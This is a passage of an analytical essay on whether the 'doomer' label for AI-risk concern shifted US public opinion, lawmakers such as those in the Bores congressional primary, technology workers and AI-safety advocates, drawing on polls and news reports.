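If the label persuaded anyone, it should have persuaded Republicans first, since the politicians they support were using it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers some evidence that it did. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If concern had risen as much among conservatives as among liberals, it would have reached 64%, so one could credit the label with keeping it 20 points lower.

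That calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved together, which is unlikely. Liberals had another reason to become more worried, because a president they distrust had allied himself with the AI industry. The gap between the parties also existed before September. In a March 2026 YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology of some kind would end the human race. In October 2025, a study by Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. The split therefore seems to be new, though the two surveys used different questions.

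Republicans are less worried than Democrats, but most of them don't agree with Trump. In the *Politico* poll, 60% of people who voted for him in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters, and 44% of his voters wanted to pause AI development. The parties differ most clearly in how strongly people feel. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

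Republican politicians also disagree with one another. In *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, Stan (2026) tested Trump's claim that Democrats had invented the campaign against data centers. A *New York Times* and Siena poll found that 47% of Republican voters and 75% of Democrats opposed building data centers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said the data center companies had dug their own grave.

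The label probably didn't cause this division. Republicans had already split over AI in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against banning state AI laws. Data centers are also a separate issue from extinction, and a rancher who objects to one nearby may have no opinion about superintelligence. At most, Trump's "hoax" posts made the disagreement harder to ignore, because they implied that a large share of his own voters had been fooled. Nolan and Forlini report a worry that the attacks could break up the agreement on AI rules quietly forming between the parties. If that happened, the label would have affected the law by making AI safety a partisan cause, even if it changed no one's estimate of the danger.

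### Legislators

The two best-documented decisions offer little sign that the label led lawmakers to oppose bills they might otherwise have supported, or to never introduce them. Governor Newsom avoided the label when he vetoed SB 1047, and the senators who preserved state AI laws were mostly worried about children, jobs and states' rights.

Public opinion puts less pressure on legislators than support for regulation suggests, because few voters treat AI as a priority. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% of Americans said in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents. In September, 86% told Quinnipiac that they wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But in Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important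 issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely yet still left AI off that list. Politicians can ignore such a worry at little political risk. People who use the label may therefore not need to persuade the public if they can persuade or frighten officials.

Campaign money is the obvious way to frighten lawmakers, and the most expensive attempt was in New York. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, had led the effort to pass the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people. He then ran for Congress in a Manhattan district where the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 would effectively decide the winner. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the super PAC Leading the Future had spent $7.6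 million against him by 17 June. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to help him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million.

Bores lost the primary, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). Leading the Future, the super PAC that had spent money to defeat him, got the result it wanted, but it's hard to credit the cult label. As Brown and colleagues describe the campaign, the super PAC called Bores's views extreme and said Anthropic had bought him, and his rivals called him a pawn in a corporate fight. The word "doomer" doesn't appear in their account. In one of the most Democratic districts in the country, attacking a candidate's corporate donors was likely to work better than using a word favored by Trump's advisers.

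The result is also weak evidence of how voters view AI policy, because Lasher had supported the RAISE Act too. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, a super PAC that backed Bores, said, "We win either way". Voters also had much else to consider. The field included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and Izaguirre and Peltz (2026), in *A Kennedy scion loses*, called the race crowded and pricey. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took no side, according to Strauss (2026) in *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*. Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by a wide margin, so money alone can't explain his loss.

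The super PAC may have been trying to influence other legislators. Bores warned that the spending would discourage them from regulating AI, and Larsen said he had stepped in because of threats "to make examples" of candidates. An assembly member in another state might see the millions spent against Bores and quietly abandon a bill, but might also notice that the other side had spent even more to defend him. An abandoned bill would affect the law and leave almost no trace. A researcher could look for this effect by counting the AI safety bills introduced before and after the race, especially in states where Leading the Future was active.

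In the general election, AI super PACs lost their biggest bet, in South Carolina, according to Stan's report in November. Koltai's analysis of their online ads suggests that voters in contests like these are rarely presented with the argument about doomers, because the ads often didn't mention AI.

### People in technology

Engineers, founders and investors have heard the label more often than anyone else. If it had influenced them, we would expect fewer of them to take the danger seriously and fewer to be willing to say so.

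In YouGov's March 2026 survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, about the same as the 41% of all Americans. But 51% of the technology workers were not concerned, compared with 45% of the public, so more of them had an opinion either way. The technology group includes anyone who ever worked in the industry, in any job, so the survey doesn't isolate the startup founders whom Andreessen was addressing.

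People who say they know a lot about AI are, if anything, more afraid of it. In the survey from the end of 2024, 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. People are poor judges of their own knowledge, and some may have learned about AI by reading about its dangers. Still, if well-informed people had come to see the fear as a superstition, one would expect them to be less concerned than others. AI researchers' estimates of the risk didn't fall between the 2023 and 2024 surveys either.

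The label could still affect what people in technology say. A founder seeking money from a firm whose leaders call fear of AI a cult has a reason to avoid the subject, and so does an employee whose manager posts about "decels". The heads of the largest AI companies face much less of this pressure, which may be one reason they could publicly endorse a slowdown within hours of Amodei's essay.

### The people it describes

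People given an insulting name can reject it, hide whatever attracted it, or become more committed to their cause. Wood cites his earlier research with Douglas on online arguments about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Commenters argued hard against having the term "conspiracy theory" applied to them, and very few accepted it for their own views, even among those who thought the US government had carried out the attacks. People who fear AI have reacted in much the same way to "doomer". Dario Amodei rejects "doomerism", and the forum post *some reasons to not say doomer* argues for replacing the word.

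Some have also kept their distance from effective altruism, but the timing suggests that the government didn't drive them away. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, about a year before the Defense Department contrasted it with "Americanism". By then people in AI safety had a better reason to avoid the name, since Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's best-known donors, had gone to prison for fraud. Signs that the September campaign had changed behaviour would include staff removing the movement from their online biographies that autumn, job candidates no longer mentioning it, and organisations turning down its money or asking donors to stay anonymous.

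The campaign didn't silence the most prominent people it attacked. Two months after Trump mocked him as a "perfect little angel", Dario Amodei published a plan more detailed than the one that had provoked the insult, listing what he wanted Congress to make compulsory. He runs one of the most valuable AI companies and is secure enough to ignore the president's opinion of him. A junior researcher who hopes to work for a federal agency has more reason to keep quiet about having once pledged 10% of their income to charity.
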